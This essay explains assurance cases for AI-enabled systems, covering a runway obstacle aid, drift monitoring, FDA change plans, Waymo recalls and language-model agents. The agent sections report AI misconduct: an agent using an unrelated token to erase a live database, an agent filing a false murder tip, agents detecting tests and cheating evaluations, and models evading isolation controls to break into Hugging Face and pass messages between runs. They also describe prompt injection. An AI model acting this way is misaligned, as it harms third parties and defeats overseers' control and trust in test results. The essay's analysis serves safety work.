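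Other sources reject the emphasis on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the site had probably come from a list that people had compiled over decades. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since software can recommend a target that people entered in its database years earlier. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision, but that person may not have had a realistic chance of noticing the error.

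The allegations about warnings point to two different failures. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". If so, people dismissed true alerts. If staff instead assumed that Maven would warn them about stale data, they took the absence of a warning as confirmation that the data was current. Both could have happened, in different offices or with different software, and a pilot could make either mistake with the runway aid.

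Human review before the strike may have added little protection. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, but would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared old and current images. A reviewer who relies on the same outdated record as the software will repeat its error, which is a common-cause failure. Time may also have been short. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available for each depends on the number of reviewers and how much they had checked in advance, neither of which is clear from the public accounts.

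### What helps people catch mistakes?

Every other remedy depends on people having enough time to respond. Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within seconds need an automatic response, and the Tempe crash supports this. Designers should plan for slow responses as well as typical ones. The warning-only version of the runway aid gives pilots five seconds to respond. If their response times follow a bell curve with an average of four seconds and a standard deviation of one second, about 16% of responses will take too long.

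Practice without the aid should preserve skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. The results from the Polish colonoscopy centres make this advice plausible, but they show a loss of skill rather than a recovery, so an airline can't use them to decide how much practice is enough. For the runway aid, pilots most need to practise approaches where a truck is on the runway and the aid gives no warning. The airline should stage these in a simulator, because deliberately making the aid fail in service would endanger people. Bainbridge also warned that operators would stop trusting a system that was often made to fail on purpose.

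The evidence on showing the AI's uncertainty is mixed. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a simulated aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found that showing people the AI's confidence or its explanations had no significant effect across their experiments.

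The difference may be partly due to how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the runway aid divides its alerts into "probable" and "possible". If 90 of the 100 true alerts and 10 of the 1,000 false ones are labelled "probable", that label will be right 90% of the time. Only 1% of the "possible" alerts will be true, and pilots may start ignoring them, including the ten a year that mark real obstacles. Labels also can't help with obstacles that the aid misses altogether, but a separate indication that haze or glare has degraded the camera's view might.

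After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds. The NTSB said that the second operator and the cameras begin to address the lack of supervision, but its report doesn't measure how many more hazards operators caught afterward. The cameras also detect only where a person is looking, and Bainbridge's operators could look at the numbers they wrote down without noticing what they were.

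All these remedies aim at calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. A questionnaire can record how much pilots say they trust the aid, but testers learn more from what pilots do when it is right and when it is wrong:

| Pilots in a simulator | Follow the aid when it is right | Follow the aid when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it too much | 95% | 90% |
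| Trust it too little | 50% | 10% |
| Have well-calibrated trust | 95% | 10% |

The testers should report these figures separately for haze, low sun and other conditions, because pilots may trust the aid appropriately on average but too much in haze. They also have to keep the aid's errors rare, because the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. A test with frequent errors could therefore make pilots seem more vigilant than they would be in service. Even if the aid is wrong in 1 scene out of 20, which is far more often than pilots would meet in service, testers need 6,000 scenes to observe 300 responses to an error.

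### The crew in the safety case

The runway aid is meant to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 occupied runways, but a version that detects 99.9% of them misses 1 in 1,000. Its developers might argue that the aid and the crew together meet the target, which requires pilots to spot more than 9 in 10 of the occupied runways that the aid misses. The developers should state this detection rate as a claim in the safety case and test it. Without a test, they should assume that the crew catches none of the aid's misses.

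The test has to use the kinds of obstacle that the aid misses. Suppose pilots overlook 5% of obstacles in clear air and 50% in haze, and 5% of occupied runways are in haze. Their average failure rate is about 7%, which seems good enough. But if 80% of the aid's misses occur in haze, the pilots' failure rate on those misses is

0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.41

The aid and the crew together would then miss about 4 in 10,000 occupied runways, four times the limit. As with a safety monitor, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10 takes about 29 successes in a row. Crews would take this test in a simulator. They must not know that an obstacle is coming, and each crew should be tested only once, because a crew that has just seen a truck on the runway will look harder on the next approach.

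The case needs a separate claim about how pilots respond to true alerts. With 300 successful responses in a simulator, testers could show that pilots dismiss fewer than 1 true alert in 100. At that rate, pilots across the fleet could still dismiss one correct warning a year and continue towards an occupied runway. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would again take about 30,000 trials, which is hardly practical with human crews. The developers can therefore support a strong claim about how often the aid warns, but only a much weaker one about how often a warning prevents a landing. The airline would also have to repeat the tests after a few years, because pilots may respond differently once they have heard several false alarms and no true ones.

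## How is assurance kept valid after release?

An assurance case that was sound when the regulator accepted it can be wrong two years later, even if nobody has altered the runway aid, because the argument depends on facts about airports, pilots and equipment that can change.

An airport might repave its runways in paler concrete or replace its yellow trucks with white ones, so that the test pictures no longer represent what the camera sees. Pilots can also start to use the aid differently. Its developers assumed that pilots would also look out of the window, but a crew that has come to rely on the aid may check the fuel instead. *AssuranceOps*, from DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that works in shipping and energy, describes similar changes for a ship's obstacle-detecting camera. The ship may call at new ports with unfamiliar objects, the sensor may wear gradually, and the crew may start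 relying on the automation in unsafe ways.

Engineers and suppliers can also invalidate the case by changing the system. If engineers retrain the model, the old test results are for a model that is no longer on the aircraft. A supplier might substitute an image sensor that meets the same specification but smooths out noise more strongly. The sensor could pass its acceptance tests and still blur away a truck that fills only a few dozen pixels.

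### Why accidents are too rare to count

Suppose one of these changes raises the aid's miss rate from its limit of 1 in 10,000 occupied runways to 1 in 1,000. The fleet meets 100 occupied runways a year, so the airline should expect one miss in ten years, and there is a 37% chance of none in that time. If pilots spot nine in ten of the obstacles that the aid misses, the airline should expect only one landing towards an unseen obstacle per century. Even a recorded miss would not prove that the aid had worsened, because an aid still at its limit has about a 10% chance of at least one miss in ten years.

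Engineers therefore look for events that are much more common than misses and whose frequency should change when the aid gets worse. One is an input from outside the operational design domain. The aircraft can record every approach with less than three kilometres of visibility, or with a picture darker than the developers allowed for. With a million approaches a year, the airline could notice within days that the share of such approaches had doubled. It would then know that the assurance case no longer covers some of its flights, but it wouldn't know whether the aid is failing on them.

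Another is disagreement with other sensors. If airport vehicles carry transponders, a computer can check whether the camera model detects each vehicle that the transponders report, though this check cannot cover deer. The runway would provide fewer than 100 comparisons a year, but vehicles are far more common on the taxiways. If the developers ran the model silently on the parts of the picture that show the taxiways, they might get 200,000 comparisons a year. If the model missed 8 vehicles in 100,000, the rate the assurance case allows, there would be 16 disagreements a year. If it missed 1 in 1,000, there would be 200, or about four a week. The airline could then detect the fault within a month, provided that whatever makes the model miss trucks on a taxiway also makes it miss them on a runway.

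Pilots' decisions are a third source of evidence. A pilot who goes around when the aid gives no alert may have seen an obstacle it missed, and one who lands after an alert has probably judged the alert false. These decisions are hard to interpret without reviewing the video, because pilots also go around for gusts and traffic. A fall in overrides could mean the aid has improved or that pilots have stopped checking it.

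### Setting a drift alarm

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), from the University of the Witwatersrand, defines drift monitoring as continuously watching a model's inputs and outputs in service for departures from the baseline set in training. A drift detector alerts engineers on the ground, whereas a safety monitor acts during the landing. The paper finds that practical guidance for this phase is vague or leaves the process to developers and operators, so the airline would probably have to choose its own alarm threshold.

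Suppose the fleet serves 100 airports. Each day, software calculates how far the average picture from each airport differs from the training pictures, which makes 36,500 checks a year. In normal conditions the result varies from day to day along a bell curve. Then something changes at one airport and raises its daily result by two standard deviations. The choice of threshold determines how soon the engineers find out, and how often they investigate nothing:

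| Alarm threshold above normal | False alarms a year | Staff time at 4 hours each | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 830 | 3,320 hours | 2 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 49 | 197 hours | 6 days |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 | 5 hours | 44 days |

The engineers can improve on all three by averaging the results over four days, which halves the random variation. The same change is then four standard deviations above normal, and a detector with the highest threshold would find it in about 8 days. This assumes each day's result is independent of the next. In practice, a week of haze can affect several airports at once, so false alarms would come in clusters and a simple calculation would underestimate them.

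False alarms take up staff time, and they also reduce safety if the airline responds to each by switching off the aid. At the lowest threshold, a one-day shutdown per alarm would keep the aid off 2.3% of the time. It would then be off for about two occupied runways a year, whereas an aid that had worsened to 1 miss in 1,000 would miss only one every ten years. The airline should therefore investigate most drift alarms before withdrawing the aid, unless it has separate evidence that the aid is failing.

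A drift detector also measures whether the pictures have changed, not whether the model is making more mistakes. A newly painted terminal could set off the alarm without affecting how well the model detects obstacles. If an airport removed the flashing beacons from its trucks, only a few pixels in each picture would change, perhaps too few to set off the alarm, but the model might start missing those trucks at night.

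### Tying indicators to claims

A list of measurements doesn't tell engineers which changes matter. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the assurance case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the team has a defeater for that claim and must investigate it. The runway aid's indicators might look like this:

| Claim in the assurance case | Indicator | Threshold |
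|---|---|---|
| The model misses fewer than 8 in 100,000 occupied runways | Vehicles on taxiways that the model misses | 5 in a month |
| The test pictures represent the runways the aid will meet | Share of approaches in haze | 7% |
| The installed version gives the same warnings as the tested one | Changed warnings when the aircraft's computer reruns 1,000 stored pictures | 1 |
| The camera, ordinary software and horn fail on fewer than 2 in 100,000 occupied runways | Failed self-tests before an approach | 6 in a month |
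| Pilots also look out of the window | Simulator crews who overlook an obstacle that the aid misses | 1 in 10 |

The haze threshold comes from the test results. If the model misses 1 in 1,000 occupied runways in haze and 1 in 100,000 otherwise, its overall miss rate exceeds 8 in 100,000 when slightly more than 7% of occupied runways are in haze. The airline can track the weather on all its approaches and act before the aid misses anything. This works only if obstacles are as likely in haze as in clear air, so the case should state that assumption too.

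The taxiway threshold allows for chance variation. A model exactly at its limit would produce five or more misses in about 1 month out of 85, while a model that missed 1 in 1,000 would do so almost every month.

DNV's recommended practice, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), gives a four-step method for connecting such measurements to the assurance case. The team first describes the system, its stakeholders' interests and the initial claims. It then plans how to support the claims, gathers evidence, and evaluates whether its confidence is justified. It repeats the steps whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence affects a claim. In AssuranceOps, the team builds these steps into the software that already trains, releases and monitors the model, so that each release also updates the case. DNV divides the case into modules, so that a new horn, for example, would reopen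 the claim about the equipment but not the one about the test pictures.

DNV contrasts this with its conventional certificates, which usually last three to five years. It warns that each new data point could invalidate an AI-enabled system's certificate. That is an exaggeration for a model with frozen weights, but a fixed expiry date also suits the runway aid poorly, since an airport could change its trucks a month after the inspection. The modular approach has a weakness too, because a change can affect a module that nobody thought was connected to it. For example, a new windscreen coating might seem irrelevant to the camera model but dim the picture at sunset. DNV supports AssuranceOps with reasoning and examples rather than a comparison of accident or fault rates, so its effect on safety is still an open question.

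### Approving changes in advance

If every improvement needs a new approval, developers may leave a known weakness in service because fixing it takes too long. But without any further approvals, the product in use may soon differ from the one the regulator approved. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a compromise that Congress wrote into law in 2022. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

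The plan has three parts. The description of modifications specifies what will change. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. Every change must maintain or improve safety or effectiveness and stay within the device's intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

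In a presentation on the guidance, the FDA describes an imaging system that uses a drug to highlight possible cancers. The plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version processes images 20% faster with statistically equivalent performance, so the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer needs a new application for a version that works with a different dose of the drug, because that change was not in the plan and could significantly affect safety.

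If aviation authorities adopted the same rules, they might treat changes to the runway aid as follows:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more night pictures from the same camera | Yes | A test on unseen pictures and a rerun on the aircraft's computer |
| A second make of camera | Yes, if the plan specifies its properties | The same tests with pictures from the new camera, and conventional equipment tests |
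| Starting go-arounds automatically | No, because the intended use changes | A new safety assessment, a lower false alarm rate and trials with pilots |

Acceptance criteria that compare each update only with the previous version can let errors accumulate. Suppose the plan allows each update to miss up to 5% more obstacles than the version before it. An aid that starts at 6 misses in 100,000 could reach 16 in 100,000 after 20 updates, well over its limit, although every update passed. The FDA guards against this by asking manufacturers to compare each modification with the unmodified device and to discuss the modifications' cumulative effect.

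If developers keep trying new candidate models, one may also pass by luck, so the plan should count failed attempts and require fresh pictures for the final test. For the runway aid, the supply of those pictures would probably limit updates more than the paperwork would, because a clean test still needs 30,000 occupied runways even with a change control plan.

According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes, which shows that the mechanism is practical. The FDA approves each protocol before anyone has the test results, so whether updated devices stay as safe as the originals depends on how well the protocol's tests detect a bad update.

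### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has far more service data than most developers of AI-enabled systems. In September it announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, a reduction of 82% (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference much too large to be luck.

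An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the claim. It compared about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The comparison required a lot of judgement about which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported, and it relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

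Meanwhile, Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes. In April and May, their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway driving in several cities in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that at least 13 entries into construction zones led to that recall. Waymo later resumed freeway service.

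*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 6 November a car also tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest construction-zone incident had happened despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide and issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. It had already fixed one fault, in how cars responded to police hand signals. It still had no fix for the closed-lane fault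 at the end of November, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, which amounts to narrowing their operational design domain.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they don't affect its injury-crash figures. Even if one of the spring incidents had injured a worker, the total would have risen from about 185 to 186, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%. The average reduction is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same roads. It is almost useless as evidence about construction zones, which make up a small part of their driving. The lack of injuries in at least 24 incidents is also weak reassurance, because by the 3/n rule it is compatible with an injury risk of about 12% per incident.

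Averages also combine results from different cities and software versions. The institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The 271 million miles accumulated over years of software changes, so they describe the current version only to the extent that it resembles earlier ones.

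Judging whether the ban makes roads more dangerous requires comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers on freeways. At Waymo's average rates, moving a million miles of travel from its cars to human drivers would add about three injury crashes, but that average covers all its roads. A car in a closed lane also endangers construction workers, whether or not passengers are safer elsewhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but their recurrence after a recall makes that hard to accept.

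Entries into closed lanes are a good safety performance indicator because they revealed the fault before anyone was hurt. To calculate a failure rate, analysts would also need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly. Before the cars return, California wants evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To show that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied, independent closures without an entry. It can collect that evidence in its ongoing freeway tests, where specialists behind the wheel can brake.

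## Do these practices work for language models and AI agents?

The runway aid does one task, and a person can usually tell from the picture whether it did so correctly. A language model, a learned model that reads and writes text, can attempt almost any task that people can put into words. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, such as a database or an email account, and running it in a loop where the result of each step feeds into the next. Some official test procedures still exclude generative AI, but many organisations already have to decide whether to rely on it.

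*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, uses the example of a charity with an agent for donor administration. The agent reads donor records, answers staff questions, and drafts and sends emails. The charity has told it not to disclose confidential donor information. Most of the practices used for the runway aid still help here, but they provide much stronger support for claims about what the agent can reach than for claims about what it will write.

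### Instructions and permissions

The charity's instruction is part of the system prompt, which is text that the model receives along with each request. It makes a disclosure less likely but doesn't prevent one. Permissions are settings in ordinary software that limit what the agent can do, whatever text the model produces. The charity could back up each instruction with a permission:

| Instruction | Permission | What can still go wrong |
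|---|---|---|
| Do not reveal bank details | The agent's database account cannot read them | A donor puts bank details in an email, and the agent repeats them to somebody else |
| Write to donors only about their own gifts | Each session opens one donor's record, and the email tool takes the address from it | Staff have merged two donors' records by mistake |
| Do not delete anything | The database account is read-only | The agent finds the password to another account |
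| Do not send mass emails | The tool sends at most 20 emails an hour without approval | The agent sends 20 wrong emails an hour |

Agents sometimes find and use accounts that nobody set up for them. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent searched out a cloud access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the storage volume containing the company's live database. The agent could do everything the token allowed, whether or not anyone had meant to give it that power. The charity therefore has to check every password and token in the files and emails that the agent can read, as well as the accounts it set up for the agent.

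Tests and permissions also support different claims. Suppose the charity runs 10,000 tests and the agent never leaks anything. The charity can truthfully report that result, but by the 3/n rule it is still compatible with leaks in up to 3 of every 10,000 emails, or 15 a year if the charity sends 50,000. Even that limit applies only if the tests were independent and resembled real emails. No number of clean tests would show that the agent *cannot* leak bank details. The charity could support that claim for the details in its database by showing that the agent has no way to read them.

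### Assumptions that fail for a general-purpose model

The runway aid's developers could divide its domain into 260 combinations of weather, light, runway and obstacle, but the charity has no such list for incoming email. One email from a donor may ask for a receipt, mention a bereavement and include a relative's message. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger may write "forward the donor list to this address", and the model may treat this as an instruction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, tools and retrieved documents. Test results for the model alone are therefore weak evidence about the charity's agent.

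Many of an AI agent's tasks lack a known correct answer. Two experienced fundraisers, for example, might disagree about how to reply to a widow who asks whether her husband's gift was anonymous. Developers often respond by claiming that a system is no worse than some baseline, which Lee and colleagues call a marginal claim. They warn that nobody may have certified the baseline either. The comparison can also hide an increase in harm. If staff send 5,000 emails a year and leak information in 1 of every 1,000, they cause 5 leaks a year. An agent that leaks at the same rate but sends 50,000 emails a year causes 50.

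Testers can use a second language model to grade the replies, but then they need to know what share of leaks the grader misses. If it catches 80% of them, 10,000 tests with no detected leaks support an upper limit of 3.75 leaks per 10,000 emails rather than 3.

A fixed version is easier to arrange, though not always under the charity's control. The runway aid's weights are frozen, but the company that supplies the charity's model may change it without notice. The charity can ask for a named version that stays the same and rerun its tests before switching to another. Rerunning tests is much more practical for the charity than for the runway aid, because at three seconds per email, a computer could run 30,000 tests in about 25 hours.

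The list of hazards is harder to fix because developers discover many of a general-purpose model's capabilities after training. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 that was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in a police tip form and falsely wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting a form. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators.

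A hazard analyst might well not have foreseen a false murder tip, but could have asked what happens if the agent sends untrue information to someone outside the company, and then recommended blocking form submissions except on approved sites. An agent has far fewer tools than possible tasks, which is a good reason to analyse its tools as well as its expected tasks.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures. In July it reported cheating in all its evaluations of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If an agent can detect that it is being tested, or pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, its results may not represent its behaviour in use.

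### Adapting the safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable general-purpose models write safety cases, as other safety-critical industries do. Much of the later work concerned "inability" arguments, in which developers use tests to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack.

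In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), York safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that many of the safety cases AI developers write concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not merely because tested planes didn't crash. They also found a published template that supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone, and no argument for why that evidence is enough.

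They recommend the usual sequence from safety engineering, in which the team identifies hazards, eliminates those it can, reduces the risk from the rest, and records who accepts the remaining risk. In their example, a model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, partly because of its training data, which is too large to clean completely. Developers therefore train the model on human feedback, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and document the remaining risk. The complete argument covers development, release and monitoring afterwards.

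The charity can follow the same steps. It eliminates one hazard by removing the agent's access to bank details, reduces another by limiting how many emails the agent can send, and asks its trustees to accept or reject the remaining risk. But it can't rely on the model developer's safety case for this. Feakins and colleagues note that one influential framework covers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer could make a convincing case that its model won't cause a catastrophe and still provide no evidence about donors' privacy.

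### One template filled in

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found three common weaknesses in safety cases for AI. Cases often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without defining the baseline or threshold. Many didn't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence had to be. At most about a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release. In response, the researchers designed reusable templates that require the writer to state any thresholds and comparisons, the quality criteria for evidence, and which changes would require the team to recheck the case.

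For the charity's agent, a completed template might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Top claim, limited to a stated use | When the agent sends receipts and thank-you letters to existing donors, fewer than 1 email in 10,000 gives somebody another person's confidential information |
| Access-limited claim | While writing an email, the agent can read only the recipient's record and messages, without bank details |
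| Tool-use-limited claim | The agent can send email only through a tool that takes the address from that record |
| Argument | With these limits, a leak requires a wrong record, a fault in the tools or another person's details in an incoming message, and these cause a leak in fewer than 1 email in 10,000 |
| Evidence | Inspection of the account settings, attempts to bypass them, and 30,000 test emails without a leak |
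| Evidence quality | The testers did not write the prompt, and the test records include merged records and donors with the same name |
| Threshold | The trustees accept at most 5 leaks a year in 50,000 emails |
| Update triggers | A new model version, prompt, tool or type of email, or any confirmed leak |

The testers can give each fictional donor a unique address and gift amount, then use ordinary software to search every email for another donor's details. This gives them a known correct answer when checking for leaks, but not when judging whether an email is tactful.

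Lee and colleagues distinguish limits set by the design around a model from limits that depend on the model's learned behaviour. If a charity restricts a model's database account so that it cannot read bank details, an engineer can check the restriction by inspecting the account. If the charity instead relied on the model to refuse requests for bank details, it would need to run adversarial tests and repeat them for each new version of the model.

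Setting a single threshold takes judgement because some leaks do more harm than others. Five leaked gift amounts might be tolerable, but one leaked address could endanger a donor who is hiding from a violent partner. Lee and colleagues warn that thresholds for AI systems are often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context. The trustees may therefore want separate limits for different kinds of information. The template makes such decisions visible, but the review includes no comparison showing that teams who use it release safer systems.

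### The objection from agent foundations

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, doubts that engineers know how to apply these methods to highly capable AI systems. According to Long, engineers run into unsolved questions from agent foundations as soon as they try to assure an advanced AI system. Agent foundations is the study of basic questions about agency, including how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of.

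An assurance case begins with a system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. Engineers overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, and have to address risks they can't control if it is too wide. They then specify the operating conditions and intended use, usually leaving adversarial use to a separate analysis.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows how unclear an agent's boundary can become. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had also turned an internal package manager, a service for distributing software, into a message board and used it to share discoveries between supposedly independent runs. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) asks whether "the agent" was the model's weights,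 one running copy, the model with its tools and memory, or the whole group of communicating copies. The answer affects what engineers should test and fix, and how they should analyze the results statistically, since runs that share information are not independent trials.

The operating conditions of the charity's agent are also unclear, partly because the agent changes them when its emails prompt replies that become its next inputs. Its intended use is also imprecise if staff tell it to "keep our donors informed" and let it choose how. Singh (2026) calls this freedom to choose a course of action "delegated discretion" in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*. Prompt injection also makes it harder to separate intended from adversarial use, because a stranger's email can redirect the agent while staff are using it exactly as planned.

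Engineers can reply that the charity can draw a useful boundary without a theory of agency, by including everything that can read its database or send its email, such as the model, the model's memory, the tools and their passwords. If the agent can affect donors only through those tools, the engineers can analyse the tools regardless of how many copies of the model are running. The charity can limit the operating conditions to receipts and thank-you letters and have ordinary software pass everything else to staff. It can also define the intended use as a list of permitted actions.

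Narrowing the agent in this way makes it somewhat less useful, because it has to search many records to answer a question such as "which donors gave more last year?" The charity could use two agents, one that can search all the records but can't send email, and one that can send email but can read only one record at a time. Staff could review emails that don't fit a standard form before they are sent. If a tenth of 200 daily emails need review and each takes a minute, staff would spend 20 minutes a day on them, compared with more than three hours if they reviewed all 200. They would still be prone to miss rare mistakes.

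The engineers' reply works well for the charity, but it is weaker for an agent whose job requires broad access. AISI met this problem in its own tests, where it had given agents internet access to match the tools available to a real attacker. In some runs, the agents went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning the evaluations. These are ordinary engineering remedies, but each restriction on internet access can make the test less like a real attack.

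The permissions also have to hold against the agent. OpenAI's isolation controls did not, so a claim that an agent "cannot" reach something needs evidence from people who have tried to make the agent reach it. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems*, another sceptical essay, doubts that anyone can give strong safety assurances for a system that wasn't designed to be formally verifiable. Engineers can design a small email tool with verification in mind, even though nobody designed the language model that way. A general-purpose model that the public can use for almost anything may have no comparably small set of tools to verify, and Long's objection is much harder to answer there.

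### Teams of agents

If the charity divides the work among several agents, each may leave the safety checks to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by comparing single agents with teams that used the same model. Each team had eight coders and a project manager that divided the work. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

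In one task, the agents used 400 patient records to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers then ran the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on these patients. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. An average of $1,000 allows treatment for only 14 patients, so the program would miss at least half the cases.

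Teams of agents tended to let more patients go undetected to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent, which means they missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. The researchers then estimated how much each alternative arrangement improved on the basic team, before and after allowing for differences in these three behaviours:

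| Alternative to the basic team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| A team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| A team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| A team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| A team with both the lead and the specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

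The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. Most of the lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that the role worked by getting someone to check and fix the complete program. The specification seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable arrangement.

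The comparison between arrangements is good evidence because the researchers changed the team's structure while keeping the task and the model the same. The explanation is less certain because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. This may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, and differences in checking explained these gaps less well. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't show that a team will behave safely on another. The study covered only Claude models and goals designed to conflict, so the gap may be a different size at the charity.

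The practical lesson probably applies to language models and AI agents too. A charity that uses a team of agents to email donors should make one of them responsible for checking each finished email against the donor's record, with authority to stop it, and should test all the agents together. If they all run on the same model, the checking agent may make the same mistakes as the others, so the email tool should still check the address with ordinary software.

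### Practices that capability has outpaced

AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems", and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. This supports Feakins and colleagues' criticism of safety cases that focus on release, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. AISI proposed working with developers on shared practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

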